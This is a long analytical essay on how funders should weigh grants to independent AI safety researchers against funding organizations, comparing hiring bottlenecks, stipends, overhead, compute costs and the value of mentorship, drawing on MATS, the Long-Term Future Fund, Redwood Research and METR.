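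The field may also give people too little reason to found organizations. *AI safety undervalues founders* claims that researchers tend to get higher status, higher pay, and better access to offices and advisers than founders do.

### Where they stand now

Neither Gleave nor Hobbhahn seems to have publicly retracted his view. Gleave went on to found FAR.AI, a research organization, which is roughly what one would expect from his 2020 answers. Hobbhahn wrote in his earlier advice that independent research had an important role, and he was much less favorable to it in his 2023 essay. But the earlier advice already included his worry that people would treat independent research as the answer for everyone organizations had no room to hire, so his emphasis seems to have changed more than his view.

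Oliver Habryka, who managed the Long-Term Future Fund with Gleave, thought its light evaluation process suited small projects. He didn't think the fund could judge an organization well enough to justify giving it $1 million a year, or even $500,000. He has since started Lightcone Commons. The fund's former managers will oversee the distribution of up to three-quarters of its remaining money, mostly through that platform's first round. *Closing the LTFF*, a manager's announcement of the fund's closure, includes grants to individuals among those that were most exciting to make.

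## When no organization has a place for the researcher

A funder can agree with Gleave that most people do better work in an organization and still pay some of them to work alone, because the organizations may have no room. People who hold this third view say that the field has more capable people than jobs, and that someone without a job in the field will do little or no alignment research unless a funder pays for it. If they're right, a grantee who gets half as much done in a year as an employee still adds half a researcher-year that the field wouldn't otherwise have had.

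How much independent grants add depends on how many capable people organizations turn away and on who gets the grants. A grant to someone who will soon receive a job offer adds much less research.

### How fast organizations can grow

In 2020, Gleave estimated that most safety organizations could grow by only 10% to 30% a year, because he believed people learn research by apprenticeship. Software companies can grow faster because they don't teach each new hire to program from scratch. He thought organizations could free up some senior researchers' time, for example by having juniors advise one another, but that this would at most double the growth rate. More applicants would let an organization pick better people without necessarily hiring more.

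Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 67 active organizations with about 600 full-time technical staff. Its growth rates, 24% a year for organizations and 21% for staff, appear to fit Gleave's range but can't test his estimate, which was about growth inside existing organizations. McAleese assigned each organization its present headcount for every year since its founding, so his staff total can rise only when someone starts a new organization. In his data, Google DeepMind already had 30 safety researchers in 2010. His earlier count of about 300 technical staff in 2022 implies growth of 26% a year since then, though some of that may come from organizations he had left out before.

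Interviews give a better idea of what holds organizations back. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. At technical organizations, the shortage of senior people who could supervise others was still a major obstacle. Even with money available, each senior person could mentor only a few juniors before quality suffered, so organizations looked for people who needed hardly any supervision. Some larger organizations had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them. Teichman presented this as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and MATS chose the interviewees. Still, their account is close to the one Gleave gave five years earlier.

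### How many people are left over

In his 2023 essay, Hobbhahn guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places. The lower figure counts people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting a job, and the higher one includes people who would need up to half a year and a decent mentor. He said he had no solid methodology and relied on his impressions of Apollo's applicants, of people the labs and training programmes had rejected, and of conversations with others who were hiring. Someone Anthropic rejects may well have applied to Redwood and MATS too, so the same person can be counted several times.

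Even if the higher figure is right, it is weaker support for individual grants than the lower one, because most of the extra people it includes need a mentor, which a grant doesn't provide.

Fellowships publish better data on selection than employers do. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers for that summer's programme. Mentors invited 519 applicants to a work test or interview and ranked 189 of them. If only the ranked applicants were acceptable, MATS had 1.5 acceptable candidates per offer, and if everyone invited was, it had about four. The first ratio is probably too low, because mentors have little reason to rank more people than they need, and MATS had already removed 1,187 applicants before mentors reviewed them, using a composite score based on a language model's grading. The second includes people the mentors then decided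 against. MATS isn't unusually selective, since it made offers to about 6% of applicants and Pivotal, a research fellowship with 129 alumni, typically accepts about 3%.

Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published material on hiring, puts the number of people finishing such fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500. A year earlier, McAleese counted about 1,100 people in the whole field, including 500 in policy and other non-technical work. At his growth rates (21% for technical staff and about 30% for the rest), the field would add roughly 280 posts a year, or one for every seven to nine fellows. A commenter suspected that he was undercounting by 50% to 100%. Even if the true total is double, the field would add only one post for about every four fellows. Neither writer makes this rough calculation, which leaves out jobs that open when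 someone quits and fellows who already have a job or a degree to return to.

It is also hard to reconcile with what fellows do afterwards. Zurek cites MATS's figure that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If 80% of 2,000 fellows did so in one year, the field McAleese counted would more than double. Either the field is growing much faster than he estimated, or other programmes place far fewer of their fellows than MATS does. Zurek considers the second explanation possible. In a MATS alumni survey (2026), at least 83% of respondents from each recent cohort were at AI safety organizations, but the people who answered were probably the more successful ones. The survey's table also lists every respondent from the latest cohort as being at a frontier lab, which is hard to believe.

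*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews with employers, recruiters and experienced professionals trying to enter the field. It reports that posts stayed open for months despite many applicants. One organization received 670 applications for a single special-projects post, and a hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance. Some interviewees had met employers who would rather leave a post empty than risk the wrong hire. Zurek noticed that many fellowships also take fewer people than they have room for.

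The field can be short of staff and still have no job for a promising junior researcher who is applying for a grant. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) lists 69 posts that eight safety organizations were advertising on 17 June. Of these, 46% had an explicitly senior title, and only 6%, or about four posts, suited someone early in their career. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that employers struggled most to find chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Few of these people would be asking for a year's money to do alignment research alone.

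### The fund that filled the gap, and its successor

In 2024 a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund argued for keeping it open, largely because few others would fund such people. Most major funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. The manager estimated that $1 million paid for roughly ten person-years at a typical stipend of about $100,000, enough to support both five to ten people in training and two to five full-time independent researchers. The manager considered this the smallest scale at which the fund could do its job, and arguably too small.

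The manager didn't claim that these people were better off alone. The fund planned to make more grants to people who had some training and could already do useful work, "even if they'd be even more productive working for a research-oriented organization". In a typical MATS cohort, more than two-thirds of the fellows applied to the fund, and grants to them worked much like Gleave's "bridge" funding. (The manager also wanted some researchers outside the AI companies because they would be freer to criticise them. That reason would survive even if every applicant had a job offer.)

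The manager hoped that other organizations would take over the fund's functions, but doubted they would do so soon. Less than two years later, on 11 August 2026, the fund's managers announced its closure. Caleb Parikh, who had led it, explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that other grantmakers had by then set up large programmes for technical safety and career transitions. He also thought the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well was a shortage of people who notice underrated ideas and act on them, more than a lack of time to evaluate applications. Since 2017 the fund had made over 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000, though not all were for AI. It had about $3.7 million left, of which roughly $0.9 million was to seed a successor.

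EA Funds launched that successor, the Transformative AI Fund, on the same day, with Lowe Lundin as its full-time head. It will still make small grants to individuals, but Lundin justifies them differently. "What's scarce is organizations", he writes in the EA Funds launch post. He thinks the field has plenty of courses, fellowships and grants that develop people, but much less that helps anyone start an organization to employ them. Most new organizations begin with small cheques, and a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens. He expects more people to try to found something if the attempt costs them less.

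By this reasoning, an early grant can be worth much more than the recipient's own research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder makes twenty grants of $25,000 and one of them leads to an organization with five research posts. The grants cost $500,000 in total, or $100,000 per post before salaries. If the organization would have started anyway, the grants created no posts.

Nobody knows how many potential founders are waiting for initial funding. Zurek found only anecdotes and arguments, not solid evidence, that AI safety has too few founders, although she guessed that the field could use more. The new fund has no record of its own yet, and its first quarterly report is due by the end of 2026. The donation platform Giving What We Can says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that it can't rely on its evaluation of the old fund to judge the new one.

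### Who takes the job instead

Suppose a researcher would produce 0.5 units of research in a year working alone on a grant, 1 unit in a post at an organization, and nothing if she gets neither. Without the grant, she would have had an 80% chance of being hired. The next candidate for the same post would produce 0.9 units. These numbers are illustrative.

If the next candidate takes the job, the organization loses only 0.1 units in the cases where it would have hired her. The grant therefore adds

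0.5 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.42 units.

If the post stays empty, the organization loses the whole unit in those cases, and the grant adds

0.5 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.3 units.

So the same grant to the same person can increase or reduce the total amount of research, depending on whether the employer hires someone else. If it does, her own chance of getting the job matters much less, and the grant would add 0.4 units even if she were certain to get it. If the post stays empty, the grant reduces the total whenever her chance is above 50%. If her chance is 80%, the grant adds research on average as long as the next candidate has more than about a 42% chance of getting the job.

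An empty post does save a salary. At the $250,000 used earlier, the employer saves $200,000 on average (80% of the cost). If it can buy research elsewhere at its usual rate of one unit per $250,000, it gets 0.8 units and the total rises from −0.3 to 0.5. But an employer that couldn't find a second acceptable candidate probably can't spend the money that well. If it gets half as much research per dollar, the total is 0.1.

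The next candidate may also have been doing something useful. If he gives up independent work worth 0.3 units to take the job, the gain of 0.42 falls to 0.18. This loss is easy to overlook, though in a field where many capable people do no alignment research, someone further down the chain of replacements will usually make up part of it.

The first case seems closer to the truth for junior research posts. MATS made 126 offers and had another 63 people on its waiting list, so a mentor whose first choice drops out can often find someone else. Senior posts are harder to fill, and leaving one empty loses more research. Suppose the researcher would also have supervised two juniors who each produce 0.5 units, and the organization can't hire them without her. Leaving her post empty then loses two units, and the grant adds 0.5 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.1.

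Hobbhahn's paradox makes this awkward for funders, because the applicants best able to work alone are often the ones employers most want. A researcher might produce 1 unit in a post but only 0.3 alone, and have a 10% chance of getting the post. A grant to work alone then adds a modest 0.29 units if the next candidate fills the post, or 0.2 if it stays empty.

A funder would therefore do best to support people who can work alone but whom organizations can't or won't hire. Several of the exceptions in Hobbhahn's earlier advice fit this description. To help identify such people, a funder could ask applicants where else they have applied and how far they got.

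### The same test for organizations

A grant to an organization can also add less than it seems to. Suppose a donor gives a nonprofit $250,000, which is what it costs to employ one researcher there. If the grant creates a post and the new hire would otherwise have left the field, the grant adds one unit of research. If the new hire gives up independent work worth 0.5 units, the grant adds only 0.5.

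Another donor might have paid for the post anyway. In that case, the new money frees up that donor's money, and its effect depends on how that donor then uses the freed money. Lightcone Commons does this by design. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, funders there who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. A new funder who joins covers part of what the others would have paid, leaving them more for other things. Grants to individuals can also free up other donors' money.

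The organization may also put the money in reserve. Reserves can prevent layoffs in a bad year, but they produce no research in the meantime.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the grant creates a post worth one unit, a 30% chance that it replaces money another donor then spends half as well, and a 20% chance that it sits in reserve. On average, it adds 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65 units, or 2.6 per million dollars, compared with four per million if it were certain to create the post. The $100,000 grant to the researcher with an 80% chance of a job appeared to add five per million. It adds 4.2 per million if the next candidate takes her post, but subtracts three per million, before counting the salary saved, if the post stays empty. A funder who makes these deductions for only one kind of grant will tend to favor the other.

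The chance that a grant creates a job changes over time. In a comment on Hobbhahn's 2023 essay, Thomas Kwa wrote that the Center for AI Safety lacked the money to hire, and that FAR.AI would hire only one research engineer in the next few months for the same reason. A grant to either might have led fairly directly to a new job. By late 2025, many of the organizations in Teichman's interviews were short of supervisors even when they had money, so a grant for another junior researcher was more likely to end up in their reserves. A grant to hire a supervisor could still have created several places, if they could find one.

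## What a year of research costs: pay, overhead and compute

The examples so far assume that a year of research costs $100,000 from an independent researcher and $250,000 from one at an organization. Both figures are reasonable for people who need little compute. They are too low for experiments on large language models, where the gap between independent and institutional costs is also proportionally much smaller.

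### Pay

In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund explained how it set grantees' pay. A fund manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry, in the place they planned to live, and compared 70% of that with the amount requested. If the two were close, the fund paid the request. If not, the manager could adjust the amount based on factors such as the applicant's record, but was more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one. This was a rule of thumb, mainly for new and unproven grantees, and the managers sometimes disagreed about amounts.

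The fund wanted people to be able to leave industry without a huge sacrifice. Some of its grantees could have earned more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI company, and the fund expected lower stipends to push some of them into such jobs. But grantees have little supervision, so full industry pay might attract people who hoped to do little work for it. Paying less than industry also saved money. One manager liked having a fairly objective standard because applicants could work out for themselves what to ask for.

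A reader asked why the fund didn't match academic pay instead, since most of its individual grantees seemed to be doing academic work. Another replied that universities also offer professors prestige and tenure, which a fund can't. Academic pay isn't always low. Two readers looked up computer science professors at Berkeley, and one found an early-career professor earning about $150,000 while the other found one earning more than $300,000.

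The fund's grants from January 2022 to April 2023 varied widely in size. Garrett Baker received $96,000 for a year of alignment research and John Wentworth received $180,000. The fund also approved $220,000 for a year's work by Alexander Turner, who studies how training shapes a model's goals. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, received $100,000 for two years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was paying the other half of her stipend, so her full stipend was about $100,000 a year.

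Most grantees got less. Just over twenty of the grants funded one person for six months of study or research in technical AI safety, and their median was about $29,000, or a little under $60,000 a year. Under the 70% rule, that would correspond to an industry salary of only about $84,000. Many of these grantees were beginners or lived in cheaper countries, and some probably got little because they asked for little and the fund seldom raised low requests. In 2024 a fund manager called a stipend of about $100,000 typical, which corresponds to an industry salary of about $143,000. Even Turner's grant was well below the $280,000 that the rule would give someone who could earn $400,000 in industry.

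Fellowships now publish their rates. MATS offered $5,000 a month for autumn 2026 and has raised this to $6,400 for the fellowship that starts in January 2027. The new rate is equivalent to $76,800 a year, plus housing, meals and travel. Anthropic pays its fellows in the United States $3,850 a week, or about $200,000 a year. One fellow in Berkeley could therefore receive 2.6 times the stipend of another working on a similar project.

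Salaries at established nonprofits are closer to Anthropic's rate. METR, a nonprofit that measures what the most capable AI models can do, paid the four technical staff who had no income from a related organization between $144,693 and $243,560 each. These figures come from its 2024 tax filing, as summarized in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. In the same year Redwood Research paid its chief scientist $322,610 and its chief executive $283,465, according to Siviq, a website that republishes American nonprofits' filings.

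### Costs that fall on the grantee

A stipend is worth less to a researcher than a salary of the same size. The Long-Term Future Fund didn't provide grantees with health insurance, an office or administrative help, and they had less financial security than employees. One of the fund's managers thought self-employed people should get 20% to 40% more than employees to make up for insurance, payroll taxes and paperwork.

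That addition nearly cancels the discount from the 70% rule. Suppose someone could earn $200,000 in industry and would accept $140,000 from a nonprofit. An equally attractive grant would have to pay $168,000 to $196,000, which is 84% to 98% of the industry salary. If the funder pays only $140,000, the grantee has to cover the difference out of the stipend or go without insurance.

The true addition may be smaller. Redwood spent about $100,000 on payroll taxes and benefits in 2024, or 13% of wages. An independent researcher who compared independent work with employment in the United States found that his self-employment tax was about the same as the combined payroll taxes of an employer and employee. He could also claim a tax deduction that employees don't get, so he thought he was slightly better off on his own even before counting an institution's fees. He warned that this could differ by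 income and country. Neither calculation includes the hours a grantee spends choosing an insurance plan and filing taxes, which an organization's staff would otherwise handle.

Offices are easier to price, because some funders provide them. Anthropic's fellows can use a shared workspace in Berkeley or London. OpenAI offers its safety fellows desks at Constellation, a nonprofit workspace in Berkeley, but they can also work remotely. A grantee who works from home saves the funder the cost of a desk.

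### Location

The fund based its offers on local pay, so grants to people in cheaper places were far smaller. Iván Godoy received $6,000 for six months of full-time study and research, during which he also planned to start a research group in Buenos Aires. At that rate, Turner's stipend would support eighteen people for a year.

Supporters of research hubs outside the most expensive cities think funders should take more advantage of the lower costs there. One of them, who was considering opening such hubs, claimed that $150,000 a year could employ three top professors from Eastern European universities. Someone replied that a top professor who wanted $50,000 a year to work on AI safety would get the money immediately, but hardly anyone like that applies. If so, the savings are real, but funders can't realize much of them until somebody recruits these professors.

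Another participant lived near Dallas, where housing costs a third to a fifth of what it does in the San Francisco Bay Area. A salary of $150,000 buys a comfortable life there, but a skilled programmer can find a local job that pays more, and funders have to compete with that job even where rent is low. This suggests that funders would save more in countries where all employers pay little than in cheap American cities.

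The savings also shrink when a funder sets pay to suit an expensive city. Anthropic pays fellows in Britain £2,310 a week, or about $3,000 at $1.30 to the pound, which is only 22% less than the American stipend.

Organizations can hire in cheaper places too. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that demonstrates dangerous capabilities of AI systems, reported spending $336,070 on research by 18 people in Europe, according to Siviq. That averages less than $19,000 each, so many probably worked part-time or for part of the year. Independents who live somewhere cheaper therefore have a cost advantage only over organizations that want their staff in Berkeley or London, as many do. MATS, for example, prefers fellows to work in one of those cities and considers remote participation case by case, for exceptional candidates.

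### Overhead in three nonprofits

Redwood Research spent $2.92 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. About $680,000 of this was a one-off transfer to Constellation, which Redwood was spinning off as a separate organization. The remaining $2.24 million comes to about $374,000 for each of the six employees Redwood reported.

Staff and contractors accounted for about $197,000 of that. Another $104,000 went to three companies that supplied computing and access to AI models. Everything else, including office costs, accounting, equipment and membership dues, came to about $73,000.

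Six may be too high a number to divide by, because American nonprofits report everyone they employed at any point in the year. Three people received practically all of Redwood's wages, and one of them left in July. But six also excludes contractors, on whom Redwood spent $337,000, including $105,000 for one person who did research management. Each full-time researcher cost about $561,000 if there were really four, or $280,000 if there were eight.

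Redwood classified $275,139 as management and general expenses, which is 12% of its spending excluding the transfer. Palisade's share was 10%. This is roughly what people usually mean by a charity's overhead, and it is only slightly higher than the 5% to 10% that fiscal sponsors charge. Most of the difference between $374,000 and a $100,000 stipend comes from higher pay and computing, not from the overhead that supporters of individual grants often emphasize. An independent researcher doing the same experiments would need the computing too.

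Wages made up almost exactly half of METR's $8.2 million in expenses. ProPublica's page for the filing lists no headcount, but if the average salary was $200,000, METR had the equivalent of about 20 full-time staff, who cost roughly $404,000 each including non-wage spending. At an average salary of $175,000, the cost would be about $353,000 each. Not all of the non-wage spending is overhead, since METR has to pay for the tests it runs on AI models.

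New groups are much cheaper. In 2023 Hobbhahn proposed that funders offer a "starter package" to groups of up to five people who want to found an organization. Each group would get $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year of research, depending on its members' experience and promise. The money would cover salaries, computing, food, an office and equipment. His upper figure is below the estimates for METR and for Redwood with six people. His lower figure would cover a typical independent researcher's stipend and nothing else.

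The Long-Term Future Fund had recently paid even less than his lower figure. It gave Kaarel Hänni and three colleagues, none of whom had an established research record, $167,480 for six months of work on detecting dishonesty in AI systems. That is about $335,000 a year, or $84,000 per person. Hobbhahn thought the agenda that came out of Hänni's work deserved at least $500,000 for a year. The cost of the same line of research could therefore depend on who judged it, even before anyone had set up an organization.

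### Universities and AI companies

American universities add a charge for indirect costs, such as buildings and grant administration, to most of a grant's direct costs. Large research universities commonly charge the federal government 50% to 60%, while many private foundations won't pay more than 10% or 15%. A researcher's $150,000 salary, plus 13% for taxes and benefits, comes to about $170,000 in direct costs. A 10% charge raises this to $187,000, and a 55% charge raises it to about $264,000. A donor considering a university therefore needs to know its rate as well as the salary to estimate the full cost.

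Virtual research institutes usually charge much less than universities do. They resemble fiscal sponsors, but they exist mainly to make independent scholars eligible for academic funding.

A donor often pays less than the full cost of academic research, because the university or another funder is already paying the salary. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund supported a year of Turner's work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley by adding $31,500 to his stipend. The fund would soon be prepared to pay him $220,000. But if Turner would have spent the year at the center anyway, the grant mostly made his life easier. The full cost of his research was the $31,500 plus everything the center spent on him.

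AI companies are the most expensive of the four. An Anthropic fellow costs about $380,000 a year in stipend and computing, not counting mentors' time. A permanent researcher who earns $400,000 would cost over $600,000 with taxes, benefits and the same amount of computing as a fellow. Permanent researchers probably use more computing than that. Donors don't pay these costs, but competition from companies for the same people raises the pay that nonprofits and grant funds have to offer.

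### The funder's time

In the spring of 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund received about 90 applications a month and granted about $1 million a month. Suppose each application took five hours to evaluate, at $100 an hour. Evaluation would then have cost $45,000 a month, or 4.5% of the money granted. At the fund's lifetime average of about $43,000 per grant, that would be nearly $2,000 per grant, including the time spent on rejected applications.

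The fund kept evaluation costs down by not analysing every grant from scratch. Its managers made explicit cost-effectiveness estimates for perhaps 5% to 20% of grants. One manager preferred to compare each application with a typical grant that only just merited funding. If the application cost three times as much, the manager asked whether it would do more good than three such grants.

The salary cost of evaluating a grant is minor even when the grant is small, but evaluation can take up a lot of grantmakers' scarce time. A former grantmaker guessed in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. They directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and the grantmaker expected the 2026 total to exceed a billion. The grantmaker had regularly seen proposals rejected or delayed, even though they seemed good enough to fund,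 because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

The same person suggested that one grantmaker might direct $10 million to $30 million a year. Over 1,800 working hours, that is about $5,600 to $17,000 an hour. If a $100,000 grant to an individual takes ten hours, the grantmaker could have directed $56,000 to $170,000 elsewhere in the same time. The fund still has that money, but some other good project has to wait. A grantmaker who spends forty hours on a $2 million grant to an organization directs $50,000 an hour. This favors organizations when money is plentiful and grantmakers are few. A funder can reduce this disadvantage for individuals by making longer grants or by using regrantors.

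### Compute

What a researcher has to spend on computing depends mostly on the research question.

A theorist needs a computer, paper and perhaps some travel. The Long-Term Future Fund paid $2,500 for one researcher's new computer in 2022 and $4,099 for another's equipment. These amounts are negligible next to a year's stipend, so independent researchers have their largest cost advantage in theoretical work.

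Experiments on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, can cost very little or more than employing the researcher. Someone studying GPT-2 small, a tiny early language model, can rent the necessary hardware cheaply. In 2023 the fund gave Andrei Alexandru $11,300 to adapt large language models for an interpretability challenge, a contest to work out what happens inside them. Redwood's computing bill in 2024 was more than fifty times that grant, and included $150,018 for online access to OpenAI's models, which researchers can query but whose internals they can't examine.

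Computing costs appear to be rising fast, judging by fellowship budgets. For summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow $12,000 for computing over twelve weeks, or a little over $4,000 a month. The autumn budget was $8,000 a month, and in January it rises to as much as $16,000, nearly four times the summer figure. Anthropic budgets about $15,000 a month. Some fellows will use much less than their budget, but a MATS fellow who used $16,000 a month for a year would cost $192,000 in computing.

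A large computing bill weakens the cost argument for funding independent researchers, even if they pay the same prices as nonprofits. Suppose an independent costs $100,000 before computing and a nonprofit researcher costs $270,000, roughly Redwood's figure. With no computing, the independent breaks even at 37% of the nonprofit researcher's output. If each also needs $100,000 of computing, the costs are $200,000 and $370,000, and the threshold rises to 54%. With $192,000 of computing each, it is 63%, and with $500,000 it is 78%. A grantee who is a little less productive than an employee can therefore be excellent value as a theorist but poor value as an experimenter, because each failed experiment wastes computing as well as time.

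A funder could give the independent researcher less computing than the employee, but that would also change the comparison of their output, because three months of experiments on a smaller model may answer a different question. Nonprofits might also use their hardware better, since one researcher can run experiments while another is writing. But a grantee who rents computers only when an experiment is ready pays nothing for idle ones.

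Some research requires a company's unreleased models, which an ordinary grant can't buy access to. Even the companies' own fellowships may not include it. OpenAI gives its fellows credits to use its models but no access to its internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. Anthropic's fellows mainly work with open-source models and publicly available services. Companies do let some outside institutions, including UK AISI, test models before release, but a lone grantee seldom has the standing or the security arrangements to ask for the same access. Independents therefore produce almost none of this kind of research, however little a year of their work costs.

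### Buying engineering from AI agents

An independent researcher with a good idea and weak programming skills used to need a collaborator. AI agents can now write code, run experiments and correct many of their own mistakes, so a grantee can buy some of the engineering that an organization would hire for. At METR, a technical employee earned up to about $244,000 in 2024, and other spending roughly doubled the cost. Spending the full $16,000 a month that MATS allows on agents would cost $192,000 a year, less than that top salary alone.

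MATS gives fellows on its non-technical tracks a budget of up to $8,000 a month, which is more than their stipend. People who write about policy rarely train models, so much of this money presumably pays for running them. The budget gives some indication of how much people might spend on this, though MATS doesn't explain how it arrived at the figure.

Organizations can buy the same agents, however, and an expensive tool is harder to justify for a researcher who costs less. Suppose an independent who costs $100,000 and a nonprofit researcher who costs $270,000 each spend another $50,000 on agents. The independent's cost rises by 50%, so output must also rise by 50% to keep research per dollar the same. The nonprofit researcher's cost rises by only 19%. If agents increase each person's output by 30%, the funder gets more research per dollar than before from the nonprofit researcher and less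 from the independent.

If the agent costs $2,400 a year, the result reverses easily. The independent's output has to rise by only 2.4% to cover that cost, and the nonprofit researcher's by less than 1%. Almost any benefit is enough, so the comparison then depends on which of the two gains more.

Independent researchers will probably gain more from AI agents than institutional ones if their main problem was a lack of engineering help. Someone at Redwood can already ask a colleague to help with a broken experiment, while someone working alone may lose a week to it. But we can't yet assume that agents can replace a supervisor who notices that an experiment isn't worth running. Agents could even make the lack of supervision a bigger problem by letting a grantee run ten badly chosen experiments in the time one used to take. A funder could test whether agents help quite cheaply by randomly giving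 some grantees a budget for them and having reviewers compare the results without knowing who got one.

### The full bill

The table below compares researchers who each use about $104,000 of computing a year, as Redwood's six employees did on average. The independent has a $100,000 stipend and a fiscal sponsor that charges 7%. The university researcher earns $150,000, and the university charges between 10% and 55% for indirect costs. The company researcher earns $400,000. No company publishes its overhead per researcher, so the table uses Redwood's. The first three cases each include an assumed $2,000 per researcher for the donor's evaluation costs. All figures are in thousands of dollars.

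| Yearly cost | Independent | Small nonprofit | University | AI company |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pay, taxes and benefits | 100 | 197 | 170 | 454 |
| Office and administration | 0 | 73 | see next row | 73 |
| Sponsor's fee or indirect costs | 14 | 0 | 27–151 | 0 |
| Compute | 104 | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Funder's evaluation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **220** | **376** | **303–427** | **631** |

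To match their output per dollar, an independent researcher has to produce 59% as much as the nonprofit researcher, between 52% and 73% as much as the university researcher, and 35% as much as the company researcher. The independent's $100,000 includes their own taxes and insurance, so they take home less than someone with a $100,000 salary.

The table compares a modestly paid grantee with the average Redwood employee, who is probably more senior. A funder should use figures for the particular people it is considering, and these can move the threshold a long way in either direction:

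| Case | Independent | Nonprofit researcher | Break-even ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Low:** a theorist on $60,000 with no sponsor; both spend $4,000 on equipment | $66,000 | $276,000 | 24% |
| **Middle:** an experimenter on $100,000; both use $104,000 of compute | $220,000 | $376,000 | 59% |
| **High:** an experimenter on $220,000 who also needs a $20,000 desk; both use $192,000 of compute | $464,000 | $464,000 | 100% |

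In the first case, the theorist can be a quarter as productive as the nonprofit researcher and still be slightly better value, because the stipend is low and there is no computing bill. If the theorist received $100,000 instead, they would have to be about 38% as productive to match the nonprofit researcher's output per dollar.

The independent researcher has no cost advantage in the last case, where the grantee has a stipend as large as Turner's, compute at MATS's highest rate, a desk and a sponsor that takes 7% of everything. The grantee therefore has to be at least as productive as an employee to yield as much per dollar.

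But someone who can earn $220,000 as an independent might cost a nonprofit far more than its average employee. If the nonprofit had to match what Redwood pays its chief scientist, its cost would rise to about $633,000 and the threshold would fall to 73%. A funder considering such an applicant should find out what the applicant would earn in a job and who would pay for the computing.

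## What supervision and teamwork add to research output

The break-even ratios in the previous section's examples run from 24% to 100%. To tell whether an applicant falls above or below the relevant ratio, a funder has to know how much more the same person would get done in an organization. Gleave and Hobbhahn both thought most people would do better in one, but neither measured it. Some evidence comes from programmes that give junior alignment researchers a mentor, and more comes from studies of scientists and inventors in other fields.

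### How a supervisor changes the pace of research

A supervisor can save a researcher a lot of time by spotting dead ends early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quarter of plausible projects work, that a successful one takes six months, and that someone working alone needs four months to recognise a dead end. On average, they meet three dead ends for every success, so each success takes 3 × 4 + 6 = 18 months. If a supervisor can spot a dead end after two months, each success takes 3 × 2 + 6 = 12 months, and the researcher's output rises by 50% with the same ability and effort.

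A good supervisor also helps choose the project. People who have spent years in a field often know about experiments that others never wrote up because they failed, which a newcomer can't learn about by reading. If a third of projects work instead of a quarter, there are two dead ends per success, and each success takes only 2 × 2 + 6 = 10 months.

But supervisors who stop projects early will stop some good ones. If a quarter of projects would work, as in the earlier case, and the supervisor ends a third of the good ones after two months, only one project in six succeeds. Each success then takes 5 × 2 + 6 = 16 months, and the gain over working alone shrinks to an eighth. If the supervisor ends half of the good projects, a success takes 7 × 2 + 6 = 20 months, and the researcher would have done better alone. Supervisors are probably most likely to misjudge ideas unlike anything they have seen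 work, which are the ideas that supporters of individual grants most want to fund.

Other benefits come from colleagues as much as from a boss. A colleague can find a bug that would have wasted a month of work, or run the experiments while you write. A colleague waiting for your half of a paper also gives you a reason to finish it. An independent researcher with two regular collaborators and a desk in a shared office might get most of these benefits. Experienced advice on what to work on and when to stop is harder to find without an employer or a mentor.

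Working with others takes time too. Half a day of meetings and reports each week takes up 10% of working time, which would stretch the 12 months per success to more than 13. A team of five has ten pairs of people who may need to talk, and a team of ten has 45. People who share a supervisor may also share the supervisor's errors, so ten of them can spend a year on the same wrong assumption.

Supervisors also give up research of their own. For example, a senior researcher who would produce 1.5 units a year alone, but spends a fifth of the year on each of four juniors, gives up 1.2 units. If each junior's output rises from 0.4 units to 0.8, the juniors together add 1.6 and the group ends up 0.4 ahead. If it rises only to 0.6, they add 0.8 and the group ends up 0.4 behind. The juniors produce more in both cases, so a study that follows only them will make supervision look better than it is, unless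 they later become good supervisors themselves.

### What mentored programmes report

MATS gives fellows both supervision and the company of peers. According to MATS's *Winter 2024*, fellows develop their research directions with their mentors and become more independent as the programme goes on.

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. The survey received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, and had no comparison group. Of those who replied, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a post on LessWrong, an online forum. When asked how MATS had affected their publications, 78% said the work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. In answer to another question, 10% thought MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 8% thought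 it had made the quality "much higher".

Given the 78% figure, MATS could have multiplied publications by about 4.5 or barely increased them. The multiple of 4.5 assumes that only 22 of every 100 publications would have appeared without MATS. But the 78% combines two answers, one of which was "possibly", and a person can answer "possibly" when the chance is one in ten. Alumni were also comparing MATS with whatever they would have done otherwise, which for some was a job in another field. A funder would want to know how they would have done with the same stipend and no mentor.

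Asked what they got out of the programme, 82% of MATS alumni said their peers were the most valuable part or a significant portion of the value, and 72% said this about mentorship. The less useful mentors generally had little time or little experience. The finding about peers is mildly encouraging for independent research, because a funder can pay for a desk near other researchers without creating a job. But MATS chose those peers from a large pool of applicants, and the peers in an ordinary shared office may not be as good.

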